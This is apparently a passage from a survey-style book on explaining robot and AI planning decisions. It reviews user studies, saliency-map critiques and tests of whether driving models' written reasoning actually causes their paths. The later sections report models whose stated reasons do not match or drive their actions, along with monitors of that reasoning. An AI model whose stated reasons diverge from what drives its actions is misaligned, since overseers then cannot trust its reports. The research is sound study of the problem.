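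In one user study, participants watched a simulated robot cross a building and judged whether its plans would work and were the best available. Their map lacked some details, which they could request as explanations. Most participants judged the plans correctly and found the explanations useful and easy to understand. In another study, participants explained plans to a teammate who might have a different map. Most of their explanations matched types that the method produces, and when asked to reveal as little as possible, they mostly gave the smallest sufficient correction. The book gives no numbers for these results, so it is hard to tell how strong they are.

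Model reconciliation assumes the robot's model is correct. If a person gives the classroom a 10% chance of leading to the goal and the robot gives it 90%, the method corrects the person's estimate. If the robot is wrong, its explanation passes the mistake on to the person. Stein's algorithm instead changes the robot's estimates until the robot agrees with the person. Both methods can reveal the disagreement, but only someone who knows the building can tell which estimate to correct.

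### When the choice is a path through space

A motion planner works on a finer scale. It computes a trajectory that must satisfy constraints such as avoiding collisions. For an arm reaching for a door handle, the trajectory is the series of positions its joints pass through. Few trajectories have names, so a person who wants to ask "why not that way?" has to draw the alternative.

Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (2021), built two planners that accept such drawings. The person sets a few points along the path they expected, and the program joins them up. If the path would hit something, one of the planners looks for a similar path that wouldn't, asks whether the person meant that one, and compares its cost with that of the robot's path. In their example, the cost is the sum of the squared joint movements between successive points.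 This is an explicit consequence, as Stein's second criterion requires, but few people would find the number intuitive.

The planners can also explain failures. When a simulated robot couldn't grasp a water tap, the program tried dropping different combinations of constraints. It reported that the task would be possible without the speed limit and with the target 15 centimetres away. The number of combinations doubles with each added constraint, from eight for three constraints to 1,024 for ten.

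Some explanations are about the algorithm instead of the world. In one case, the robot went around one side of a table because the planner had only ten seconds to search, and with 30 seconds it would have found the path on the other side. A subgoal planner that considers only eight regions at a time might need the same kind of explanation. If it left a hallway out of its calculation, the reason for its choice would be that limit rather than a probability.

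Brandão and colleagues asked 29 roboticists, with a median of four years' experience in motion planning, to rate four example explanations. The median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each. The median answer was a neutral 4 when they were asked whether the planners they normally used gave satisfactory reasons for failure. The two scores aren't closely comparable because the second question was about planners in general, not the same problems. Three participants wanted to know why the second path around the table took longer to find, for instance because of a narrow passage. The study measured only whether experts liked the explanations, since nobody had to use one to repair a planner or predict what it would do.

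### Trade-offs between named costs

A robot often has to balance several aims. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, consider a robot that crosses a building while trying to save time, avoid collisions and keep out of people's way. Its model is a Markov decision process, which resembles a POMDP except that the robot always knows the state. The planner minimises a weighted sum of the separate costs,

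$$C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

where Qᵢ is the expected amount of cost i when the robot takes action a in state s, and kᵢ is its weight. An engineer has to connect each cost to something people understand. Time and collisions are easy to report as numbers. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the program instead counts the places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive".

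To explain a plan, the program looks for alternatives that improve one cost at a time, considering only plans that no other plan beats on every cost. A template then states what the robot would gain and lose. For example, the robot might say that another route would save five minutes but add an expected 0.4 collisions, and that it doesn't consider the time saved worth it. The method relies mainly on explicit consequences and few outcomes, because it reduces the consequences of a whole plan to three named costs.

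Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations with 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and judged whether each of three routes the robot proposed was the cheapest available. Some routes were the cheapest at the participant's prices, while others were the cheapest at different prices. Everyone saw each route on a map with its time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw an explanation with one to three alternatives.

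The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with explanations. In the fitted model, a typical participant's chance of answering a typical question correctly rose from about 68% to 89% when the proposal matched the person's prices, and from about 44% to 75% when it did not. Confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. People were no less confident about the mismatched proposals, even though they judged them less accurately.

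These are large improvements, but participants who received explanations had less to work out. They were given the likely candidates with their costs, while the others had to find better routes on the map themselves. The experiment therefore shows that seeing alternatives helps people judge a plan, but not that they could predict the robot's next trade-off.

### When a good plan turns out badly

That robot had a complete map. When part of the world is hidden, a sensible plan can turn out worse than the one a person would have chosen. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) gives the example of a robot that searches a grid for a missing person and earns a small reward for visiting a particular place. After the search, a user who has learned where the person was draws a path that passes through that place and then goes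 straight to the person. In that search, the user's path would have scored 334, while the robot's scored 270.

To explain the robot's choice, the method compares the two plans over every place where the missing person might have been. It counts the expected occurrences of each "feature", a named event that may earn reward:

$$\mu_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \phi_i(b_t, a_t)\Big]$$

φᵢ is the probability, according to the belief at step t, that feature i occurs. The discount γ makes later events count for less. A plan's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its feature's reward, so the explanation separates how often a feature occurs from how much reward it brings.

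| Feature | Reward | Robot's policy | User's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the missing person | 500 | 0.731 | 0.296 |
| Visiting the place of interest | 3 | 0.036 | 0.684 |

Kraske and colleagues suggest explaining that the robot's policy finds its target about twice as often, and that the target matters far more than the place. They wrote this explanation by hand and left automatic translation to future work. It also doesn't mention the discount. A reader would probably take 0.731 to be a 73% chance, but the true chance is higher because the discount reduces the number whenever the search takes time. One plan could score higher than another just by finding the target sooner.

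The comparison also treats the user's path as fixed, while the robot's policy reacts to observations. A human rescuer who noticed signs of the missing person nearby would presumably change direction. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which the subgoal planner avoids because "follow the hallway first" includes what the robot would do after finding a dead end. Kraske and colleagues' study consists of two worked examples and has no participants.

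### Different aims and large search trees

People may also disagree with a plan because they want something different from it. *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to infer this difference from a single suggestion. In its example, a program assigns two repair workers to three buildings with faulty heating or cooling. An unrepaired fault carries a penalty of 250 points in the first building and 125 in each of the others. The program sends both workers to the first building, and the user suggests sending one of them to the second.

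The method looks for the smallest change to the program's weights that would make the user's suggestion at least as good:

$$\min_{\hat\phi}\; \lVert \hat\phi - \phi \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_{\hat\phi}(b, a_{\text{user}}) \ge Q_{\hat\phi}(b, a_{\text{program}})$$

φ is the list of the program's weights, φ̂ the estimate of the user's, and Q the expected value of an action given the belief b. In the example, the weight on the first building's penalty falls from 1 to 0.68 and the others hardly change. The program could then tell the user that they seem to care only about 70% as much about that building as it does.

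This method resembles Stein's search for changes that reverse a decision, but it changes what the planner values and leaves its beliefs unchanged. A user who suggests splitting the workers may think one is enough to fix the first building, and the message would then misrepresent the user's reason. In the classroom door example, the person and the robot both want a short journey but disagree about a probability, so changing what the planner values would not identify the source of their disagreement. Kraske and colleagues also note that many sets of weights fit a single suggestion. They present the example as a proof of concept, with no user study.

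The values of Q come from DESPOT, a planner that searches a tree of possible futures from the current belief. The user sees only the result of the search. Extracting rules from such trees is another way to make them understandable. Kraske and colleagues (2024) describe work by Mazzi and others on POMCP, a planner that builds its tree from many random simulations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Mazzi and colleagues express unwanted decisions as rules about the belief and block actions that break the rules. A rule might let the robot enter a room only if it is at least 90% sure that the floor is clear. Such a rule is easy to check and could explain why the robot stayed out of a room, but not why it preferred one permitted room to another.

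### Leaving out what the question doesn't need

Even someone with the right model may not be able to reason through it. In *Explain It As Simple as Possible, but No Simpler* (2025), Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati use the example of a robot cook that reports it can't bake a cake. Its full model includes its arm movements and the chance that it drops something. Neither matters here, because the robot has no whisk and can't mix the batter. It couldn't bake the cake even if it never dropped anything, and the chance of dropping things can't make baking possible.

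Given the person's question, the method simplifies the full model as far as it can without changing the answer. It can drop facts, treat chance outcomes as certain, remove irrelevant actions, or consider only one step towards the goal, such as making batter. The person receives the simplified model and an example, in this case an attempt to bake that fails at the mixing step. The method applies Stein's third criterion after planning, whereas the subgoal planner already makes its decisions with a simplified model.

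Sreedharan and colleagues divided 180 people into six groups of 30. Participants read a dialogue in which a user asked why a trip to board a flight couldn't take less than an hour, then had to work out how to speed it up. One group received a model with all four simplifications, four groups received a model with one of them missing, and the last received the full model. The researchers excluded people who ran out of time or failed a question checking whether they had read the instructions. The times below are averages for people who answered correctly.

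| Model | Length (characters) | Correct answers | Time | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All simplifications | 1,493 | 22 of 27 | 238 s | 85% |
| Chance outcomes kept | 1,805 | 23 of 27 | 281 s | 81% |
| Irrelevant actions kept | 2,274 | 24 of 27 | 370 s | 81% |
| Whole trip instead of one step | 2,429 | 17 of 24 | 249 s | 67% |
| All facts kept | 3,211 | 20 of 24 | 300 s | 67% |
| Full model | 4,596 | 18 of 21 | 394 s | 90% |

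People given the simplest model needed about 40% less time than those given the full one, but they weren't clearly more accurate. Among the people analysed, 81% answered correctly with the simplest model and 86% with the full one. However, the researchers excluded nine of the 30 people given the full model and only three of those given the simplest, perhaps because the full model was too much to read. Counting everyone recruited, more people answered correctly with the simplest model (22) than with the full one (18).

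People took longer when the model included irrelevant actions than when it included unnecessary facts, although the second text was over 900 characters longer, so length was not the only thing that affected their time. The full model took the most time but received the highest satisfaction score, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only satisfaction, such as the one with the 29 roboticists.

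### A stated probability or a plain sensor report

None of these user studies tested whether people can use a probability that a robot reports. Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested this in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), with a simulated robot that used a POMDP. They recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. Each participant carried out three missions with the robot, each of which involved searching eight buildings for information.

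The robot entered each building first and reported whether it was safe. The participant then chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start again. As soon as they went in, participants learned whether the robot had been right.

The robot had six versions. Three were always right, and three had a faulty camera that failed to detect gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe. In each group of three, one version gave only its verdict, one added its confidence (for example, 78%), and one described what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. The confidence came from the robot's belief and was lower when the faulty camera conflicted with the other sensors.

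| | Faulty: verdict only | Faulty: confidence | Faulty: sensors | Reliable: verdict only | Reliable: confidence | Reliable: sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.53 | 6.27 |
| Followed the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
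| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except compliance, the share of decisions in which people followed the robot. With the reliable robot, no difference between explanations was significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to study the explanations of a robot that was never wrong.

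The faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, so a person who always followed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only its verdicts were right 71.9% of the time. Those who also heard its confidence were right 91.9% of the time, which means they had become good at recognising when to ignore the robot.

The results for trust are harder to interpret. People who heard how confident the faulty robot was trusted it almost as much as they would have trusted a perfect one (6.15 compared with 6.18). They may have rated it highly because its explanations made it more useful, but their own success may also have influenced the ratings. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reports a later analysis that included these data. People who had made more correct decisions rated the robot as kinder and more principled, even after allowing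 for the version they had worked with. An increase in correct decisions from 72% to 92% would add about 0.6 points to the kindness rating. There was too little complete data to tell whether success also affected ratings of ability, which Wang and colleagues used as their measure of trust.

The results for stated confidence and sensor reports did not differ significantly. The two groups that had a faulty robot and an explanation had only 19 and 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But both groups did far better than the group that heard only verdicts, so a percentage seems to have been about as useful as a plain description.

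The two explanations probably helped in different ways. People who heard percentages could adopt a rule of thumb, such as ignoring any verdict below 75%. The sensor reports let people notice that the camera had seen no gunmen while the microphone had picked up a hostile conversation, and only these reports could show that the camera was broken. Wang and colleagues found it worrying that people who heard percentages also felt they understood how the robot made its decisions, since percentages give no information about that.

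People without special training could act on a probability, which is encouraging for Stein's approach. However, the participants had ideal conditions for learning how reliable the robot's percentages were, with 24 buildings and an immediate answer at each. The percentage also fell when the robot was likely to be wrong. People would not get that warning if P_S stayed at 90% for classrooms that were dead ends. Each percentage in the experiment was also about a single building, whereas P_S is one of several numbers in a plan.

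A companion paper, Wang, Pynadath and Hill's *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), includes an earlier version of the sensor report that left out the microphone. This version barely helped people with the faulty robot, who made 74.0% of their decisions correctly and succeeded in 43.0% of their missions. When the camera missed a gunman, nothing else in the report indicated he was there, so an honest explanation did not help people decide. The earlier report also differed from the later one in other ways, such as including advice about the protective gear, so the missing microphone may not fully explain the result.

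The two papers give the same averages for several groups, so they seem to share data and shouldn't count as two independent experiments. The companion paper also reports that all the incomplete records came from groups that received explanations. If less careful participants were more likely to leave gaps, excluding their records would have made the explanations look somewhat more helpful than they were.

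### Behaviour that needs less explaining

A robot can also avoid some questions by behaving in ways that people understand without an explanation. Researchers call a plan explicable if it is close to what the person expects the robot to do, and legible if it makes the robot's goal easy to identify.

An explicable robot at the classroom door would follow the hallway, as most people would. If the robot's estimates are right, this adds 34.25 metres to the average journey, using the distances given earlier. If the robot has overrated the classroom, taking the hallway would correct its mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a robot may have no plan that fully matches what the person expects. For example, Fetch has to tuck its arm even when this looks unnecessary, so it has to explain the step.

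Legible planning requires a model of the observer. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), Persiani and Hellström assume that people judge a possible goal by how efficient the robot's actions so far would be if it were heading there. For each goal g, they compute

$$R(g) = \frac{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for } g}{\text{cost of the cheapest plan for } g \text{ that includes the observed actions}}$$

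and make the probability of the observed actions, given that goal, proportional to $e^{R(g)/\tau}$. The smaller τ is, the more strongly the observer favours the goal that fits best.

Suppose a robot is going to a kitchen 20 metres away, but a person thinks it might be going to a laboratory that is equally far. The shortest routes share their first ten metres. At the end of that stretch, R is 1 for both rooms, so the person can't tell which is the goal. Another route to the kitchen is 24 metres long and leads away from the laboratory. After ten metres on this route, R is 20/24 for the kitchen but 20/40 for the laboratory, because the robot would have to turn back to reach the laboratory. If τ is 0.1 and both goals seemed equally likely at first, the person now gives the kitchen a 97% chance. The robot travels four extra metres in total to make its goal clear.

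Persiani and Hellström use an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans for the robot's true goal. They score each plan by its average legibility per step, minus a penalty for length. Their robot can also take into account that an observer knows less than it does. In one example, a rescue commander doesn't know about obstacles that the robot has detected, and the robot drives over some of them to avoid seeming to head for the wrong room.

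They tested the method on nine standard planning problems, with ten versions of each. Without a penalty for length, the legibility score rose by 54% on average, but the plans became about twice as long. In a block-stacking problem, the plans became roughly six times as long, because the method found loops of actions that kept raising the score. A small penalty reduced the average gain to 16% and the extra length to 36%. A larger penalty removed the extra length and nearly all of the gain. The paper's references stop in 2020, so it doesn't compare the method with newer methods.

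No people watched these plans, and Persiani and Hellström leave open whether their score matches human judgement. They cite experiments with robot arms by Dragan and colleagues, in which people preferred legible movements and found it easier to work with a robot that used them. Those movements showed people what the robot was reaching for. But the person at the classroom door already knows the robot's destination. They want to know why it expects to get there through a classroom, and a legible route can't show them that.

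## Explanation methods for learned policies and language-model planners

A robot with no readable model can't explain a choice by correcting a person's model or comparing named costs. Its policy may be a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), that turns camera images directly into movements. No part of the network is labelled "hallway" or "chance of a dead end". To explain why this robot entered the classroom, researchers can study the network from outside or train the robot to give reasons in words.

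### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the policy's input that highlights the parts that most influence its output. One method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this for every patch. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or paint over whole objects.

Like other forms of feature attribution, a saliency map doesn't show why the highlighted part matters, so people tend to supply a reason themselves. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

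Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game and checking whether the saliency map changed as expected. One popular belief is that agents playing Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. An agent that had learned to recognise tunnels should have responded to them about equally wherever they were.

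The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was nearly always salient. When the researchers altered the score in four ways, the agent played worse, to different degrees, while the maps stayed much the same. So the score affected the agent's play, but the maps didn't show how. In the third test, moving enemies closer to the player had almost no effect on how salient they were, although the maps had seemed to show that the agent watched nearby enemies.

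These tests support the conclusion of Atrey and colleagues that a saliency map can suggest an explanation but can't confirm it. If a map highlighted the classroom door, an engineer would have to move the door in a simulator to find out whether it was the reason the robot went in. The tests don't show that saliency maps always mislead, because they involved two games and one type of agent.

### Selected moments, separate rewards and causal diagrams

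Other methods describe what an agent does or what it gains. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, shows people short clips of an agent at important moments. It measures the importance of a state s by how much the choice of action matters there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Q is the agent's estimate of how well things will go after it takes action a. The classroom door would score highly if the two options differed by 34.25 metres, while a stretch of corridor where all movements are about equally good would score near zero. In the Amirs' user study, people judged agents' abilities more accurately from these clips than from simpler selections. A viewer might learn from the clips that the robot often enters classrooms, but not why it does so.

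Reward decomposition splits the agent's estimate into parts with names:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each Q_c covers one source of reward. If a robot loses a point per metre travelled and further points for disturbing people, its values for the classroom might be −90 for distance and −5 for disturbance, and for the hallway −124 for distance and 0 for disturbance. It could then explain that it accepted a small disturbance to save 34 metres. Sukkerd and colleagues computed similar trade-offs from an explicit model, but here the network learns the numbers directly. The numbers don't show what the robot would do if the classroom were a dead end.

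In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition and saliency maps on 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Only people who saw both kinds of explanation understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

Madumal and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), used causal diagrams to explain an agent's actions. A person draws a diagram of which quantities in the task affect which others, and a program learns the strength of each link from the agent's experience. An explanation follows the links from an action to the reward, for example from building a supply depot to having more soldiers to destroying more enemy units. In a study with 120 people, participants predicted the agent's actions better with these explanations than with two alternatives.

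The method needs the whole diagram in advance. Because the diagram describes how the game works rather than how the policy makes decisions, the agent could have built the depot for a different reason. Researchers have since looked inside the network itself. In 2025, for example, Bush and colleagues read plans from a Sokoban agent's network. Baier and colleagues noted in 2026 that researchers had done very little to apply model reconciliation to learned policies, even though people can also misunderstand these agents' tasks and abilities.

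### Attaching the user's concepts afterwards

The main alternative to interpretable design is to let the agent make decisions by any method and explain them in the user's own terms. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this for contrastive questions. Its method is an early version of the translation layer that Kambhampati and colleagues later argued for.

One of their examples comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent plans to jump over a skull to reach a key, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The method needs a simulator of the task and a list of the user's concepts, such as "skull on the left" or "on a ladder". For each concept, a classifier trained on examples decides whether it is true in a given state. The program then works as follows:

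1. Simulate the user's alternative and find the first action that fails.
2. List the concepts that were not true at that moment. The list includes negated concepts, such as "no skull on the left".
3. Sample nearby states in which the same action works.
4. Cross off every concept that is missing from any of those states, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
5. Report one of the remaining concepts as the missing condition. If none remains, report that the list of concepts is incomplete.

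In this case, the answer is that walking left requires there to be no skull on the left. If the alternative would work but costs more, the program looks for concepts that guarantee a high cost:

$$C_{\text{abs}}(K,a) = \min\{\,C(s,a) : \text{all concepts in } K \text{ are true in } s\,\}$$

C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and the program estimates the minimum cost from samples. A user who suggests attacking the skull might learn that an attack with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's entire plan costs 20.

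The program also calculates how confident it should be. Let P be the current probability that the action requires a certain concept, and q the fraction of all states in which the concept is true. Each time the action works in a sampled state where the concept is true, the probability becomes

$$P' = \frac{P}{P + q(1-P)}$$

If P starts at 50% and the concept is true in half of all states, five such samples raise it to 97%. If the concept is true in 99% of states, they raise it only to 51%, because it would probably have been there anyway. (The full version also allows for classifiers that make mistakes.)

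Sreedharan and colleagues prove that for any finite set of states, some list of concepts reproduces the agent's model exactly, so every comparison between plans gives the same result. The proof creates a separate concept for each state, which makes a list no person could use. It shows that a suitable vocabulary exists, but not that the user has it.

The warning about an incomplete list is more useful in practice, but it misses some gaps. Suppose a robot can open only unlocked doors, and the user's list has "lights on" but not "unlocked". If the lights happen to be on in every sampled state where the door opens, the program will report that opening the door requires the lights to be on. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from the user's own concepts can easily confirm what the user already believes.

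The program found the correct condition or cost in every test. The tests covered four failed alternatives in Montezuma's Revenge and variants of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The classifiers were over 99% accurate. For Sokoban, the concepts came from students who had tried the game, and six students produced 25 different concepts for one variant.

The user studies were also encouraging. In one, 19 of 20 people found an explanation that named the missing condition more useful than one that only pointed out the failed action. In another, people played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. After each invalid move, they saw either the missing condition or a saliency map that highlighted the switch.

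| Explanation | People | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 23 | 44 s | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 s | 53 |

The difference is large, but the first group was told almost exactly what to do. The study shows that a sentence about a switch is clearer than a highlighted switch. Participants were learning the rules of the game, so the results don't show that they understood how an agent made its decisions.

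The method has the same limit, because it explains why the alternative is worse according to the simulator, which may not be the agent's reason for rejecting it. The two match if the agent chooses well by the same simulator, as Sreedharan and colleagues assume. A policy that jumps over the skull without predicting the danger would get the same explanation as one that predicts it.

Incomplete knowledge makes the method harder to use. The experiments used deterministic games, in which the program could try the alternative and observe the result. A robot at the classroom door can't simulate a hallway it has never seen. It would have to sample possible hallways from its belief, and the answer would then depend on probabilities like those in Stein's explanations. Attached concepts could still help describe what the robot has seen, such as the classroom's second door.

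### A sentence about a decision and a variable in it

Many newer robots can describe their decisions without a separate explanation method. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. Some of these models write out brief reasoning before they act. Such a robot might write that it is entering the classroom because it can see another door at the back.

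This may be a true sentence about the decision without being part of how the robot made it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the action. They define the strict form of faithfulness by an intervention. If someone changes the written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera images must not be able to restore the original path by some other route. For reasoning that consists of a single stated decision z, this condition is

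$$P(a \mid \text{do}(z = z'),\, o) = P(a \mid z')$$

where a is the action, o is what the robot observes, and "do" means that someone overwrites the text with z′.

The estimates in Stein's planner pass the equivalent test. Changing the classroom's estimate from 90% to 10% makes the robot in the earlier example follow the hallway. The camera image can affect the choice only through the estimates, so it cannot counteract the change. The decision therefore depends on P_S, even if P_S is a bad estimate or means something other than its name suggests.

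### Alpamayo-R1's list of driving decisions

NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 looks like an attempt to give written reasoning this role. It writes one sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and then produces a path for the next six seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, defines a closed list of 15 driving decisions, seven about speed (such as yielding or following the vehicle ahead) and eight about sideways movement (such as changing lanes).

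The list is used to label the training data. For each video clip, the annotator picks at most one decision about speed and one about sideways movement. The annotator also records the causes, which must have been visible in the two seconds before the decision, and combines decision and causes into a sentence. These rules prevent vague reasons, such as "the vehicle should be cautious", and causes that only became visible later. People labelled about a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

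People can name these choices, as Stein's first criterion requires. But the trained model writes free text in the style of its training sentences, rather than picking an entry from the list and passing it to a planner. The path also depends on the camera images as well as the text. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of the model that produces the path has access to everything the language part has processed, including the images. The model could therefore learn to produce the path without using its own sentence.

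### Editing the reasoning to see if the path changes

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models by editing their reasoning while keeping the images the same. Some edits changed the stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", or inserted a decision from another scene. Others deleted the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler. The researchers subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the reasoning, since any change of wording might disturb a model slightly.

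The table shows how far the path moved on average. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 3.24 m |
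| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1, responded most consistently to meaning, but even its largest shift was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between the two Alpamayo versions is the newer one's additional reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the link between text and path.

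Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. The right response to a new decision may be to move the car by less than a metre, so a small shift doesn't always mean the model made little use of the text. Low sensitivity to false text can also be good for driving, since a safe car shouldn't steer into a truck because someone edited a sentence. But it makes the text a poor account of why the car drove as it did.

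Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited reasoning matched their paths. When AutoVLA's reasoning indicated left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in another. The other two models did no better than chance, with matches in 59 of 121 scenes for Alpamayo-R1 and 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5.

The Alpamayo figures may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers looked only at where the path ended and several of Alpamayo's driving decisions are temporary. In an "out-of-lane nudge", for example, the car briefly crosses the line to avoid an obstacle and then returns to its lane. A car that followed its written decision exactly could therefore finish to the left or right of where it started, especially on a bend.

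AutoVLA's results show that a sentence can accurately describe a path without causing it. In the first dataset, the model's stated direction matched its path over 90% of the time, yet rewriting the stated decision moved the path by only about 0.2 metres. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions. Someone could use AutoVLA's sentences to predict which way it will go, but changing them would be an unreliable way to correct its path.

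In a third test, the researchers edited the images to remove the object named in a model's stated reason. In all the cases they examined, the new reason no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the reasons reflect what is in the picture. But the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's output described nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the output described nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

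Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found a similar disconnect by training models with different inputs. Training without written reasoning made little difference to driving scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them considerably. One model that received only this information as text, with no images or written reasoning, did as well as or better than a model given all of these. As Manalu and colleagues point out, comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model uses its own text, but the result does show that a model can learn to drive well on such tests without written reasoning.

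A model's general understanding of causes doesn't seem to guarantee suitable driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have moved on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. The models' accuracy on these questions was not correlated with the accuracy of their paths, though with so few models, the test could have missed a moderate relationship. The questions also didn't test the reasons the models give while driving.

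### When the words do matter

Other experiments found that correcting a robot's reasoning can change what it does. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to monitor a robot's reasoning as the robot writes it. If the reasoning seems likely to end up wrong, the monitor steers the robot towards better words. With Alpamayo-1.5, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model.

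In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would speed up because the light for going straight was green, although the car was about to turn left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. With corrected reasoning, it slowed down. Over 300 difficult simulated drives, the monitor reduced the collision rate by 30.4%. These drives were selected because the original model strayed far from the recorded route, so some might have gone better on a second attempt anyway. But the monitor did better than a method that generated four versions of the reasoning and used the best, which would also have benefited from further attempts.

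These results are compatible with those of Manalu and colleagues. Shifting a path by half a metre or braking slightly earlier may be enough to avoid a collision. Karnik and colleagues also looked mainly at decisions to slow down, while the comparison of stated and actual directions covered only left and right.

For a robot arm controlled by a model called DeepThinkVLA, the monitor raised the share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm's success rate over 1,509 attempts hardly changed. When the robot wrongly wrote that it had already grasped the cream cheese, for example, correcting the sentence made little difference to its next movements.

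Yet Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that the same model's actions can depend strongly on the reasoning it writes. They used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the camera image doesn't show which task the robot should do. When the instruction named the wrong object, the robot usually failed. They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model would have written for the right one. This raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points and improved all ten tasks, though success remained 38 points below normal. Wrong reasoning can therefore also mislead the robot.

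The difference is probably because the camera can show whether the arm is holding the cream cheese, but not that the user wants the stove turned on. The text mattered when it contained information that the robot couldn't get from the image, so a written reason is more likely to affect the action if the part that chooses the action has no other source for the same information. Stein's planner applies this strictly, because its equation never receives the camera image. Paudel and colleagues' object-search robot does too, because its language model affects the route only through the probabilities it supplies.

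### Training for better reasons

Engineers could train a model to give reasons that match its actions. Foutter and colleagues first checked whether ordinary training already does this. They compared, on 200 scenes, versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. A person judged whether each sentence fitted the scene. The later version often had a better path even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

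They then trained a critic to check a driving model's reasoning for consistency. The critic checks whether the description fits the images, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the path carries out both. Rewarding the driving model for consistency made it 1.6 times as responsive to rare, artificially edited situations as a leading existing model.

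Foutter and colleagues prove that a strictly faithful model would always pass a perfect consistency check. An unfaithful model could also pass by choosing its path directly from the images and generating a consistent explanation alongside it. The critic can therefore detect some unfaithful reasoning but can't show that the rest is faithful.

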